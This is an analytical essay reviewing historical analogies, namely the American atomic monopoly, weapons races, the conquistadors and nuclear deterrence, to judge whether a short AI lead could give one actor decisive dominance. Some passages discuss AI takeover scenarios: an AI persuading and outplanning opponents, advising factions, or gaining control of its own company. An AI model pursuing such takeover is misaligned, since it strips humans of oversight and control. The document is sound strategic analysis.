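- The process would begin with a survey of Soviet uranium, before the United States revealed anything comparable.
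- Private companies could do much of the mining and refining.

The United States would hand over its bombs only at the end and could keep making them until then. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, each would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay.

Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, which critics thought hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the real sanction would be war, and a veto could not prevent other countries from going to war. The order of the steps was much more important. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, observed that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of their research and of their uranium. Baruch was asking them to reveal both before the United States decided whether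 to go ahead.

In December 1946 the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission approved the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which observers understood as a veto. By then the American and Soviet governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would have failed even with better diplomacy. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb and would not accept foreign inspectors, and many American officials supported control only on terms that required the United States to give up nothing. Inspection posed a deeper problem, because a system thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them what to bomb, while a looser one could have missed a secret project. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that an agreement might have been easier if the two countries had been equal in both nuclear and conventional strength.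 If so, the monopoly was itself an obstacle to controlling the bomb, because it meant that whichever side moved first would have been vulnerable.

The plan's central idea still has supporters. Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024), whose work Hatz reviews, have revived it for newer technologies.

### Ord's lessons for AI

Ord estimates that knowledge of American and British breakthroughs took roughly two months to two years to reach Moscow. He therefore warns AI developers not to count on a secure lead. He thinks companies would find secrets even harder to keep than Los Alamos did, since they lack wartime powers and remote, guarded towns.

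Ord also considers the objection that the Soviet Union was unusually successful at spying on the Manhattan Project, since no other country did it nearly as well. Soviet agents had spent years recruiting idealistic communists, and many of those who helped them thought they were assisting an ally against Hitler. The American government was itself sending Moscow industrial information and some deliberately impure uranium. Ord agrees that these conditions were special but still expects spying to work well for those who try it. He suggests that a belief in open technology could motivate leaks much as communism did.

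Ord's range is a better guide to how long a secret lasts than to how long a lead lasts, because a rival who learns an idea may still need years to use it. Soviet scientists had a very detailed description of the bomb by October 1945 but needed almost four more years to build one, because they had to find uranium, build reactors and separate plutonium. A rival who steals an AI method may likewise need years to build the data centres for it, though one who copies a finished model would not.

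His point about feasibility applies more directly to AI. A company that sells access to a new model shows every competitor that the capability is achievable, much as Hiroshima showed that an atomic bomb could be built. Competitors can learn this without stealing anything.

### What one monopoly cannot show

The American monopoly ended just as the arsenal was becoming large. If the Central Intelligence Agency's most probable date for the first Soviet bomb had been correct, the United States would have remained the only nuclear power until mid-1953. It had 841 weapons in 1952, about 65 times as many as in 1947, and it tested a hydrogen device in November 1952. Part of this growth was a response to the Soviet bomb and the war in Korea, so the United States might have built fewer weapons without them. But even a few hundred would have made Harmon's estimates obsolete, and nobody knows whether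 Stalin would have kept refusing to bargain.

It is also unclear whether American restraint would have lasted. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, public support for a preventive war grew noticeably only after 1950, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb. That support could have been far more dangerous if the United States had still held a monopoly. A dictator in Truman's position would not have had to worry about war-weary voters, and nobody can say what Stalin or Hitler would have done with an atomic monopoly.

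Truman showed less restraint toward Japan than toward the Soviet Union. Within a month of the first test, he approved the use of both available bombs on Japan, which could not strike back at American cities or overrun American allies. The Soviet Union could not reach American cities in 1948 either, but its army was within a few hundred miles of Paris. An owner of advanced AI whose rivals could not threaten its allies in this way would have one less reason to hold off using it.

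## Could a short lead let one actor dominate?

The United States had the atomic bomb to itself for four years and won few concessions with it. People who think an AI leader would do better usually argue that AI will advance much faster than nuclear weapons did, so a lead of months could be worth more than those four years. Nick Bostrom made the best-known version of this argument in *Superintelligence*, and Daniel Kokotajlo later extended it to fast but fairly smooth AI progress.

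### Takeoffs and gaps

Bostrom compares the length of the takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, with how far ahead in time the leading project is of its nearest rival. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else begins. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it together, and none will get overwhelmingly far ahead. If it lasts months, Bostrom thinks either outcome is possible.

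To estimate the gap, he drew up a table of past technology races between states, mostly in nuclear weapons and rockets. His table gives years, but the dates of the first successful tests and launches allow a count in months:

| Capability | First | Second | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 or November 1955 | 9 or 37 months |
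| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Long-range missile | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months |

As Katja Grace summarises the chapter, Bostrom found that leading projects had historically been a few months to a few years ahead.

These leads depend on what counts as having the technology. The Soviet device of August 1953 got only a small part of its energy from fusion, and the Soviet Union first tested a bomb of the more powerful American type in November 1955. But the American device of 1952 was far too big for any aircraft to carry.

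The winner of the missile race depends on the definition of winning, because the Soviet Union led in testing but never in usable weapons. *Are you really in a race?* dates the first successful Soviet test to 26 August 1957, the day Moscow announced it, though the flight took place five days earlier. That November, the Gaither Report, written for President Eisenhower, warned of a "missile gap". But the United States declared its first Atlas missiles ready for use in September 1959, a few months before the Soviet missile entered service, and by 1961 it had many more missiles than the Soviet Union.

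In Bostrom's simple model of the takeoff, an AI system improves at a rate equal to the effort going into it divided by its "recalcitrance", meaning how hard it is to improve. In one of his examples, people do most of the work at first, and the system's ability doubles every 18 months. The system then reaches a crossover, after which it contributes more to its own improvement than people do. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the system is a thousand times as capable a little less than 18 months after the crossover.

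In his equations, a short lead can also grow into a large one. Suppose a rival follows the same curve one month behind the leader and copies nothing. At the crossover, the rival is less than a tenth behind in ability. By the time the leader reaches a thousand times the crossover level, the rival has reached only about 25 times that level, so the leader is about 40 times as capable. If the rival is three months behind, the leader is more than 120 times as capable at that point.

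The lag in time has not grown, however, so the rival will also reach a thousandfold improvement one month after the leader did. Unless the leader is still pulling away, it has about a month to turn its advantage into something the rival cannot undo. Bostrom's curve rises without limit at 18 months. He says this is unrealistic because physical limits would slow the system sooner. When they do, the rival starts to close the gap.

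Imitation would shrink the gap faster. Bostrom thinks it usually helps followers, but may stop helping one that falls too far behind. For example, a laboratory with last year's chips may be unable to run a method it has copied perfectly.

### From thirty years to four months

Most of Bostrom's critics accept that a takeoff of a few days could give one project control. They doubt that it will be so fast. Kokotajlo (2019) therefore tried to show that a slower takeoff could have the same result. He started from a forecast by Paul Christiano, who expected something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. The argument has five steps:

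1. During the industrial era, a state 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world.
2. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of it will take between 3 years and 0.3 years, or about four months. A lead of that length should then be enough.
3. Technology projects already get a year or so ahead of their rivals fairly often.
4. Leaks and spying will speed up much less than research, because they depend on people in ordinary companies and governments. Investors will also go on funding a project for several years before it makes a profit.
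5. The leading project can therefore keep its discoveries to itself and stay far enough ahead.

Kokotajlo put the chance of this at 30 per cent or more. He meant that the leader could take over the world if it chose to, not that it would. His main worry was that the project might lose control of its AI, leaving the AI to decide whether to take over.

Kokotajlo supports the claim about 30 years with an example from naval history, where the best fleet of 1850 was obsolete by 1860, and with a thought experiment. He guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have had an advantage over the entire world of 1910 equivalent to 400 points on the Elo scale. In chess, a player with that advantage can expect to win about 90 per cent of the time.

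Past cases suggest that a 30-year lead in weapons can win battles without giving its owner lasting control, even of one country. Britain had steam warships more than 25 years before China did and never controlled the country. In 2001 the United States took about two months to drive the Taliban from power in Afghanistan, where most of the heavy weapons dated from the Soviet war of the 1980s, but the Taliban retook the country in 2021. These are imperfect tests, because neither Britain nor the United States was trying to annex its opponent. Supply would also limit such a lead. Tanks and aircraft sent back to 1910 would soon have run short of fuel and spare parts, because nobody was making either in quantity.

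The fourth step contains an assumption that decides the whole argument. A lead can be measured by the time the follower needs to catch up, or by how much progress the leader makes in that time. The two are connected:

lead in progress = speed-up of research × time to catch up

Progress here means years of work at the old rate. Kokotajlo needs a lead of 30 such years. Faster research produces one only if catching up does not become faster in the same proportion. He mentions the Soviet bomb, which took four more years despite the spies in the Manhattan Project, and that delay can serve as an example:

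| Research speeds up | Copying speeds up | Time to catch up | Lead in years of old progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| not at all | not at all | 4 years | 4 |
| 10 times | not at all | 4 years | 40 |
| 10 times | 3 times | 16 months | 13 |
| 10 times | 10 times | 5 months | 4 |
| 100 times | 10 times | 5 months | 40 |
| 100 times | 100 times | 2 weeks | 4 |

A four-year delay grows into a 30-year lead only if research speeds up at least seven and a half times as much as copying. If both speed up by the same factor, however large, the leader is no better off than the United States was in 1949.

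The Soviet delay gives Kokotajlo some support. Most of the delay came from the need for uranium and reactors, and AI might speed up such physical work less than it speeds up research. But AI could also help rivals copy a system by explaining stolen code to them.

### Christiano's objections

Christiano disagreed with how Kokotajlo had used his forecast. He argued that companies let others use their inventions because the payments fund more research. A company that hoards its inventions gives up this income and falls behind in everything money can buy, above all computing power. Its investors may fund it for a few years in a normal economy, but in one growing many times faster, they would soon be poor compared with the owners of companies that sell theirs.

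This problem is worse for a small project. Kokotajlo's example of a company that survived without profits was DeepMind, which was then losing about a billion dollars a year, or roughly 1/90,000 of world output. A project of that size would have to double more than 16 times to match the rest of the world. Christiano thought it could do this by selling extremely useful products, but then it would be spreading its technology instead of keeping it to itself.

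Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, answered this objection by pointing out that a company can sell the results of a method without revealing the method, as Google does with its search engine. Kokotajlo added that a government does not need to sell anything, because it can tax an economy booming from public AI and spend the money on a secret project. Christiano agreed that a state might succeed. He wrote that it "wouldn't be crazy" for a major power to pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time if progress accelerated.

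They also disagreed about coalitions. Christiano expected the leader's rivals to trade with each other much as companies do now, so the leader would be competing with their combined research. Kokotajlo replied that such a large group could not keep secrets, so the leader would learn whatever the coalition learned, while the coalition would learn little from the leader. He also thought that progress in AI came mainly from a few exceptional people talking face to face, and so would be hard to share across a coalition.

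If progress depends more on chips, energy and data, Christiano's position is stronger, because a secretive project cannot get these from conversation. The later growth of AI favours him here. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper, reports that the largest current models took more than ten billion times as much computing to build as the largest models of 2010. A coalition that controls the supply of chips can also refuse to sell them to the leader, even if all the coalition's ideas leak.

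### The mistake Kokotajlo found

In January 2021, Kokotajlo explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) that his argument had confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in time. He had noticed the mistake a few months after publishing the argument. Many readers had attacked the claim that a project could keep its lead, but Kokotajlo thought they had all missed the real error.

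Suppose the leader has 100 secret ideas that its nearest rival lacks. If the rival gains 100 new ideas a year, it needs a year to catch up. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year and needs only about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader would have to keep 1,000 ideas secret instead of 100. Kokotajlo's original model showed that the leader's hoard of secret ideas would tend to grow, and he had taken this to mean that its lead in time would last.

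He illustrates the difference with two identical cars speeding up on the way to a motorway. The distance between them grows, but the car that set off three seconds earlier stays exactly three seconds ahead. A project's lead behaves this way if every project relies entirely on its own secret discoveries. If a project makes only a tenth of its discoveries itself and takes the rest from published work, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The front car gets slightly further ahead in distance, but its lead in seconds shrinks greatly.

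Kokotajlo concluded that the original argument was wrong. When most progress is public, keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth century. In the Soviet example, shared research would speed up catching up by the same factor as everything else, so the faster pace would not give the leader an extra advantage.

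He still thought that a 30-year lead had been enough in the industrial era, and that the lead a project needs gets shorter as progress gets faster. He also thought that a single company would probably have enough of a lead if it did 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. That is much harder to achieve than being a year ahead. It also makes secrecy a sign for outsiders to watch for, since leading companies that stopped publishing and kept their best models for their own use would increase the share of progress that rivals cannot reach.

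### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

Kokotajlo also looked for cases in which a small group had beaten a far larger one without an enormous technological advantage. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, describes three from the early sixteenth century:

- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Tenochtitlán, the Aztec capital, had more than 200,000 people. He took the emperor hostage, lost the city in a revolt, and came back in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies.
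- Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He invited the emperor to a meeting, ambushed him and gave orders through him.
- Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about 1,000 European soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean so that Portugal could control the trade. Some of his opponents had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo doubts that technology alone explains these victories. Many Spaniards gave up their metal armour for Aztec cotton, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. He thinks the invaders' experience also mattered. They had dealt with unfamiliar peoples before and knew when they could break a promise, while the emperors had never met anyone like them. He infers that an AI might take over without a miraculous weapon if it were somewhat better than its opponents at fighting, planning and persuasion.

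Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued that this account left out disease, the main cause of the Spanish conquests. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed the new Aztec emperor along with a large part of the population. In Peru, an epidemic, probably also smallpox, had killed the emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and the struggle for the throne became a civil war. Africa's history seems to confirm Barnett's view. Africans had long been exposed to the same diseases as Europeans, and European states controlled only about a tenth of the continent as late as the 1870s, although their weapons had been better for centuries.

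Kokotajlo answered each point. He argued that Albuquerque got no help from epidemics, and that even if disease had cut Aztec and Inca strength by 90 per cent, the Spaniards would still have faced opponents hundreds or thousands of times their size. And if malaria and other diseases kept Europeans out of Africa, he argued, their failure there is not evidence that their weapons and experience were too weak. He added a caveat to his article that such conquests may need a time of chaos, then removed it after reading three long histories.

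The 90 per cent argument is weaker than it looks. Barnett replied that an empire which loses nine-tenths of its people keeps less than a tenth of its strength, because its chain of command collapses. This is probably right, though losses on that scale took most of a century, and the Aztecs of 1521 could still field a very large army. Disease also cannot explain every European failure. In 1513 Albuquerque failed to capture Aden, which guarded the entrance to the Red Sea, and in 1578 a Moroccan army destroyed a Portuguese invasion force and killed the king who led it.

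Local allies are a bigger problem for the claim that small forces won. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo accepts that about 98 per cent of Cortés's army was native. The city-state of Tlaxcala had its own reasons to fight the Aztecs and may have thought it was using the Spaniards. Kokotajlo now describes conquest as mainly a diplomatic process, in which each victory brings in allies for the next battle. This account is more convincing, and it could apply to an AI that advises one human faction against another. But the outcome then depends at least as much on divisions among the opponents as on the size of the lead.

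The American cases also involve a very long lead. People in Europe and Asia had been working iron for more than two thousand years when Cortés met the Aztecs, who had neither iron weapons nor horses. Only Albuquerque faced opponents with technology close to his own, and he won a chain of ports, not the empires behind them. The three cases are fair evidence that a small group can defeat a large one, but little evidence that it could do so with a lead of months. AI companies also know their competitors well and often hire from them, so the surprise that helped Pizarro would be hard to repeat against another AI company. It may be easier to surprise a government that understands AI poorly.

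### Growing instead of conquering

A leading country might dominate without fighting, by growing faster than everyone else until it produces almost all of the world's output. In 2025 Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, thought this was plausible if AI and robots replaced most human labour and growth became faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the last.

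A country with a quarter of world output, roughly the American share today, would need its output to rise about 300-fold relative to the rest of the world's to reach 99 per cent. That takes a little more than eight extra doublings. Suppose its output starts doubling at regular intervals a year before other countries' output does, and that they then grow at the same rate. If output doubles every year, the leader gains one extra doubling and ends with 40 per cent of world output. If output doubles every six months, it gains two and ends with 57 per cent. If output doubles every month, it gains twelve and has more than 99.9 per cent before the others begin.

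Faster-than-exponential growth helps the leader because each doubling takes less time than the last, so the same lag contains more and more doublings. No economy in history has grown at close to the speed needed for a short lead to bring dominance. Britain's economy took decades to double even at the height of the Industrial Revolution. An economy that doubled every month would have to build as many mines, power stations and factories each month as it had built in its entire history.

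The leader would also depend on other countries for some time. No country makes advanced chips without foreign machines and materials, and other countries could raise the price of these or refuse to sell. They could also buy shares in the leader's companies and copy its robots, which would be harder to hide than software. If they expected to end up with one per cent of world output, they would have strong reasons to do all of this early. They might also threaten force, and nine states have nuclear weapons.

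### Nuclear deterrence against an AI leader

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *Foreign Affairs* in August 2025 that nuclear weapons would probably still deter a country with much better AI. To escape retaliation, the leading country would have to find and destroy nearly all of its opponent's weapons at once, stop the order to fire them, or shoot down those that were launched. AI might help with each task, but the opponent could respond with decoys, better-hidden launchers or more missiles. The leading country also could not test the whole plan in advance, and it might lose several cities to a single failure.

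Destroying all of an opponent's launchers is hard even when each strike is very likely to succeed. Suppose an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, independently of the others. The chance of missing at least one is about 40 per cent if there are 50 launchers and about 87 per cent if there are 200. A missed submarine may carry dozens of warheads.

The calculation assumes that successes and failures are independent, but AI might make them correlated. For example, a new way of detecting submarines could find all of them or none. The blog post *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* lists three requirements for deterrence: leaders who are able and willing to strike back, weapons that survive the first attack, and damage that the attacker cares about. An actor with a lead in AI would have to remove only one of these, for instance by building shelters that let its own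 people survive retaliation.

*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the next paper in the series, breaks the problem into smaller parts. One is defeating "launch on warning", the practice of firing missiles before an incoming attack can destroy them. An attacker might do so by using stealthy weapons, disrupting communications, or leaving the other side unsure that an attack was under way. Others include finding submarines and the trucks that carry mobile missiles.

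A leader with a large enough gap in technology might manage some of this before its rivals could respond. Pruet and colleagues give the example of AI making research on undersea detection ten times as fast by 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate. The United States is building twelve *Columbia*-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles, and it expects to use them into the 2080s. Before the last one began its first patrol, submarine detection would be about fifty years ahead of where anyone would have expected it to be when that submarine retired. Pruet and colleagues warn that armed forces have no experience of "a century of military science occurring every decade".

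The example is an illustration, not a forecast, and it comes from a company with a stake in AI being seen as important. But it shows a weakness in the case for stable deterrence. Countermeasures have generally kept up because both sides had years to develop them. If one side's sensors made decades of progress in a few months, the other side could not build a new fleet in that time.

However, the leader would also have to turn its science into equipment. Even a brilliant detector design is useless until somebody builds thousands of the detectors and places them across the oceans, where rivals may notice. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thinks AI's effect on armed forces depends mainly on how well they absorb it. The science would also help the defender unless only the leader had it. Kokotajlo got this condition wrong, and it matters here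 because the century of progress gives nobody an advantage if rivals can copy it as fast as it appears.

Deterrence would probably weaken unevenly. North Korea has many tunnels but only a few dozen warheads and a small territory, so an actor with a lead might be able to disarm it long before it could disarm Russia, which has several thousand warheads spread across a vast country and at sea. The leading actor might also gain from doubt alone, because a government that no longer knew whether its submarines were safe might make concessions. But that government might instead prepare its missiles for immediate launch or attack before the gap grew wider.

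Nuclear weapons also do not deter everything. No government is likely to start a nuclear war because a rival's economy is growing too quickly, or because foreign AI systems have become better than its own diplomats at winning allies. A government also could not use nuclear weapons against a company on its own territory. Kokotajlo imagines a company gaining control of the American government, rather than fighting it, through lobbying and activism where AI gives the company an advantage. By then, the company's own AI systems may have gained control of the company.

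## How well do historical cases predict?

The American atomic monopoly suggests that the sole owner of a new weapon may gain little from it, while the Spanish conquests suggest that a few hundred men can bring down an empire. Anyone using either case to forecast what an AI leader could do has to account for several weaknesses in the historical record. People remember sudden changes best, and there are few cases, many of them connected. Writers can choose a measure after they know the result, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

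### Which cases people remember

Between 1946 and 1961 the United States spent about a billion dollars trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber. One aircraft carried a working reactor on test flights, but the reactor never powered its engines. The programme relied on the same physics and the same government as the Manhattan Project, but people who argue about AI rarely mention it, presumably because it failed.

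Overlooking cases without a jump can distort the base rate, the share of similar past cases in which a jump happened. AI Impacts found large, robust jumps in 32 per cent of the trends it chose to study, while a broader survey found them in only 8 per cent of technologies. If 8 per cent is the true rate, a list would show 32 per cent if technologies with a jump were between five and six times as likely as others to be included. A list that began with requests for examples of abrupt change could easily be that biased.

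The famous conquistadors are the ones who succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland in Florida in 1528, and only four reached Mexico alive. Hernando de Soto, who had been with Pizarro in Peru, landed in Florida in 1539 with more than 600 men, found no empire to seize and died three years later. *Analogies at War* (Khong, 1992) opens with a scene from a Werner Herzog film in which a Spanish officer persuades his companions to keep looking for El Dorado, a golden city that does not exist. He reminds them that Cortés won Mexico by disobeying an order to turn back, and they die in the search.

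### Few cases, and connected ones

Only one country has ever had a monopoly on nuclear weapons, so nobody can tell whether its restraint came from war-weary voters, allies vulnerable to attack or a shortage of bombs. To find out, a historian would need other nuclear monopolies in which some of these conditions were missing.

Governments sometimes rely on a single case anyway. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine. Its officials considered only the British oil port of Milford Haven, which they thought was the most comparable site. Two researchers later objected that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show it was safe. In 1996 the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground near the port and spilled about 70,000 tonnes of crude oil. One such accident in several decades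 might still be acceptable, but the officials had a shorter record to judge from.

Additional cases provide less evidence if they are connected. Bostrom's table of technology races lists the satellite and the long-range missile separately, but the Soviet Union won both races with the same rocket, the R-7. The American and Soviet missile programmes both built on the German V-2. A hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, so only countries that had already developed a fission bomb could win the race to build a hydrogen bomb.

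If every pair of cases has correlation ρ, n cases carry as much information about the average as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Six races with a correlation of 0.5 therefore carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

Leaders also study earlier cases and change their behaviour. Khong describes how British and French leaders came to blame the First World War on overreaction and rigid diplomacy. That made them conciliatory towards Hitler, and at Munich in 1938 they let him take part of Czechoslovakia. Truman had that policy's failure in mind when he decided to fight in Korea in 1950, as did British prime minister Anthony Eden when he attacked Egypt in 1956. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy worried about repeating 1914 and chose a naval blockade over an air strike. These decisions are not independent tests of whether firmness works, because the leaders were partly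 reacting to their predecessors' mistakes.

### Measures and alternative histories

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain can all claim to have been first with nuclear power. An American reactor in Idaho lit four light bulbs in December 1951. A small Soviet plant at Obninsk began to supply a public grid in June 1954. Britain opened Calder Hall, a much larger station that also made plutonium for weapons, in 1956, and the United States had its first large civilian plant running in December 1957. The Americans got electricity from a reactor 30 months before the Soviets, but did so on an industrial scale more than a year after the British.

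Someone who chooses a measure after the event has a good chance of finding one that shows a large jump. If an invention has ten unrelated measures, each with an 8 per cent chance of showing such a jump, there is a 57 per cent chance that at least one will. Even reasonable measures can disagree completely, as energy per kilogram and energy per dollar do for the atomic bomb.

Historians also disagree about what would have happened without the bomb. In 1946 the United States Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, even without the atomic bombs, a Soviet declaration of war or a planned invasion. Historians who later read the survey's interviews with Japanese officials found much weaker support for this conclusion than the survey had claimed.

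Some alternative histories are easier to estimate than others. Von Tunzelmann could work out roughly what Britain would have lost without steam engines in 1800 because he knew what waterwheels and windmills cost. Nobody can calculate what Stalin would have done in 1948 if the United States had had no bomb. He might have invaded Western Europe, or he might never have considered it. Even the judgement that the American nuclear monopoly achieved little is therefore partly a guess.

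### One rule, three answers

A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster treats as similar enough to the present one to supply a base rate. Laplace's rule of succession, from the eighteenth century, turns such a record into a probability. If an event has happened s times in n trials, the rule gives its chance of happening next time as

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that the event has a fixed but unknown chance p, and that before any trials every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n trials in which the event occurs s times, the weight on each value is proportional to pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ, and the average of p under these weights is (s + 1) / (n + 2).

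If the event to be predicted is one actor coming to dominate, one possible reference class is the atomic bomb alone. Another is six weapons races: the armoured steam warship, the dreadnought, the aircraft carrier, the fission bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the long-range missile. A third is the conquests of Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque.

| Reference class | Times one actor dominated | Laplace's rule | Range holding 90% of the weight on p |
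|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 0 of 1 | 1/3, or 33% | 3% to 78% |
| Weapons races | 0 of 6 | 1/8, or 12.5% | 1% to 35% |
| Conquistadors | 3 of 3 | 4/5, or 80% | 47% to 99% |

The answer ranges from one in eight to four in five, and nothing about AI has entered the calculation.

The 33 per cent for the bomb comes mostly from the starting assumption. With no cases, the rule gives 50 per cent, and a single monopoly that did not lead to domination lowers it to 33. The figure for the weapons races depends on counting each race as an independent case. If together they amount to only 1.7 independent cases, the rule gives about 27 per cent, double the original figure. The conquistadors' 80 per cent falls to 57 if the class includes Narváez and de Soto, and to 43 if Albuquerque also no longer counts as a success because he won ports rather than empires.

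The conquests and the weapons races also measure different things. Cortés and Pizarro set out to conquer, so their record is evidence of how often attempts at conquest succeed. Most governments that led a weapons race never tried to rule their rivals, so a low rate of domination may show only that few of them wanted to. An AI developer that did want to dominate its rivals might have a much better chance of succeeding than the weapons races suggest.

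All such calculations require exchangeability, as a reader of Yudkowsky's *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (2008) pointed out. This means that a forecaster has no reason to treat any case, including the next one, differently from the rest. Here, the forecaster would have to treat a Spanish captain in Peru and a software company in California as interchangeable. None of the three figures meets that condition, so none is a usable probability for AI.

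### The Vietnam decisions of 1965

On 21 July 1965 President Johnson and his advisers discussed sending 100,000 troops to South Vietnam. George Ball, a senior State Department official, argued against it. Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to South Vietnam, replied that a third world war was more likely if the United States stayed out, and asked whether the others could not see the similarity to "our own indolence at Munich".

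Khong used declassified records and interviews with officials to find out whether such comparisons influenced the decision or only helped to justify it. He concludes that officials used them to decide what kind of problem they faced, how much was at stake and which options might work. The three comparisons that mattered most were Munich, the Korean War, and the French defeat by Vietnamese forces at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. Ball thought the French defeat was the best guide, but most of his colleagues preferred Korea, where American troops had stopped a Communist invasion from the north.

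Khong argues that the Korean comparison explains more of Johnson's 1965 decision on Vietnam than Munich does. Munich was a reason to fight but gave little guidance about how. In Korea, China had entered the war after American troops advanced far into the north. In 1965, Johnson sent troops to Vietnam but rejected the heaviest forms of attack on the North.

Officials also made these comparisons in private, away from voters. That supports Khong's view, though they still had colleagues to persuade. Lodge spoke after three of Johnson's most senior advisers had attacked Ball's argument, so his remark probably changed few minds.

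Khong draws on psychology to explain why officials often use analogies badly. They tend to pick a case that comes easily to mind and looks similar on the surface, then discount information that doesn't fit it. His study is good evidence that analogies can influence a major decision. It is weaker evidence of how often they mislead people, since historians study Vietnam so much partly because the war went badly. Khong cites Kennedy's use of 1914 as a more successful example.

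*Thinking in Time* (1986), by Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, advises officials to list the likenesses and then the differences between two cases before relying on an analogy. When Cambodia seized the American ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, President Ford and his secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, compared it to North Korea's capture of the *Pueblo* in 1968. To avoid the long negotiations that had followed that capture, they sent a rescue force, and more Americans died in the operation than had been held hostage. A list of differences would have noted that the *Pueblo* was a naval spy ship while the *Mayaguez* carried cargo, and that Cambodia's new rulers had been in power for less than a month. But a list does not show which differences matter, so Ford might have sent the same force even after reading it.

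### An experiment with structured analogies

In *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong tested whether a more formal procedure helps. They had searched for earlier evidence on whether analogies make forecasts more accurate and found very little.

They sent experts short descriptions of eight real conflicts, disguised so that few people would recognise them. One was a nurses' pay dispute, another was a hostile takeover bid, and a third was a quarrel between two countries over a dam. Each description came with between three and six possible outcomes. Some of the experts simply chose the outcome they thought most likely. The others followed a procedure:

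1. They described as many similar cases as they could remember.
2. They listed how each case resembled the conflict and how it differed, and rated the similarity from 0 to 10.
3. They matched the outcome of each case to one of the possible outcomes of the conflict.

The researchers then took the outcome of the highest-rated case as the forecast, whatever the expert personally believed.

| Source of the forecast | Forecasts | Correct |
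|---|---|---|
| Chance | – | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all | 97 | 46% |
| Structured analogies, expert recalled one case | 53 | 38% |
| Structured analogies, expert recalled two or more | 44 | 56% |
| Two or more cases, and direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

Structured analogies did better than unaided judgement in seven of the eight conflicts. In 22 forecasts, experts predicted something other than what their own analogies implied. Those forecasts were right 25 per cent of the time, while the researchers' rule would have been right 45 per cent. Neither discussing the problem with colleagues nor long experience of managing conflicts helped. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* describes a companion study in which experts' confident forecasts were right 28 per cent of the time and their hesitant ones 41 per cent.

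The improvement is large but uncertain. The forecasts covered only eight conflicts, the researchers did not assign experts to the two methods at random, and the best result comes from just 23 forecasts. People who could remember several similar cases may also have already understood the conflict better.

The results are also hard to apply to AI. An expert may have lived through several nurses' strikes or takeover bids, since these happen every year, but nobody has lived through the arrival of superintelligence. The researchers also fixed the possible outcomes in advance, whereas people who write about superintelligence usually choose for themselves what counts as a similar outcome. A writer who relies on the Manhattan Project alone is most like the experts who recalled one case, and their forecasts were right only 38 per cent of the time.

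### Similarity or mechanism?

The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* defines the outside view as predicting from the results of similar past cases. An inside view starts from the details of the case at hand. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once asked a team designing a school curriculum how long it would need to prepare a proposal, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked an experienced member how similar teams had done. The man recalled that about 40 per cent had given up and none had finished in less than seven years, and Kahneman's team ended up taking eight.

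Yudkowsky accepts such results but denies that they apply to AI. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), he told Hanson that an outside view needs data close to independent draws from the same distribution. He added that people tend to choose analogies after deciding what the answer should be.

He later offered a test in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010): the new case should differ from the old ones no more than they differ from each other. Student essays pass this test. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which is when they said they usually finished. Self-improving AI fails the test because past revolutions differ enormously from each other and from AI.

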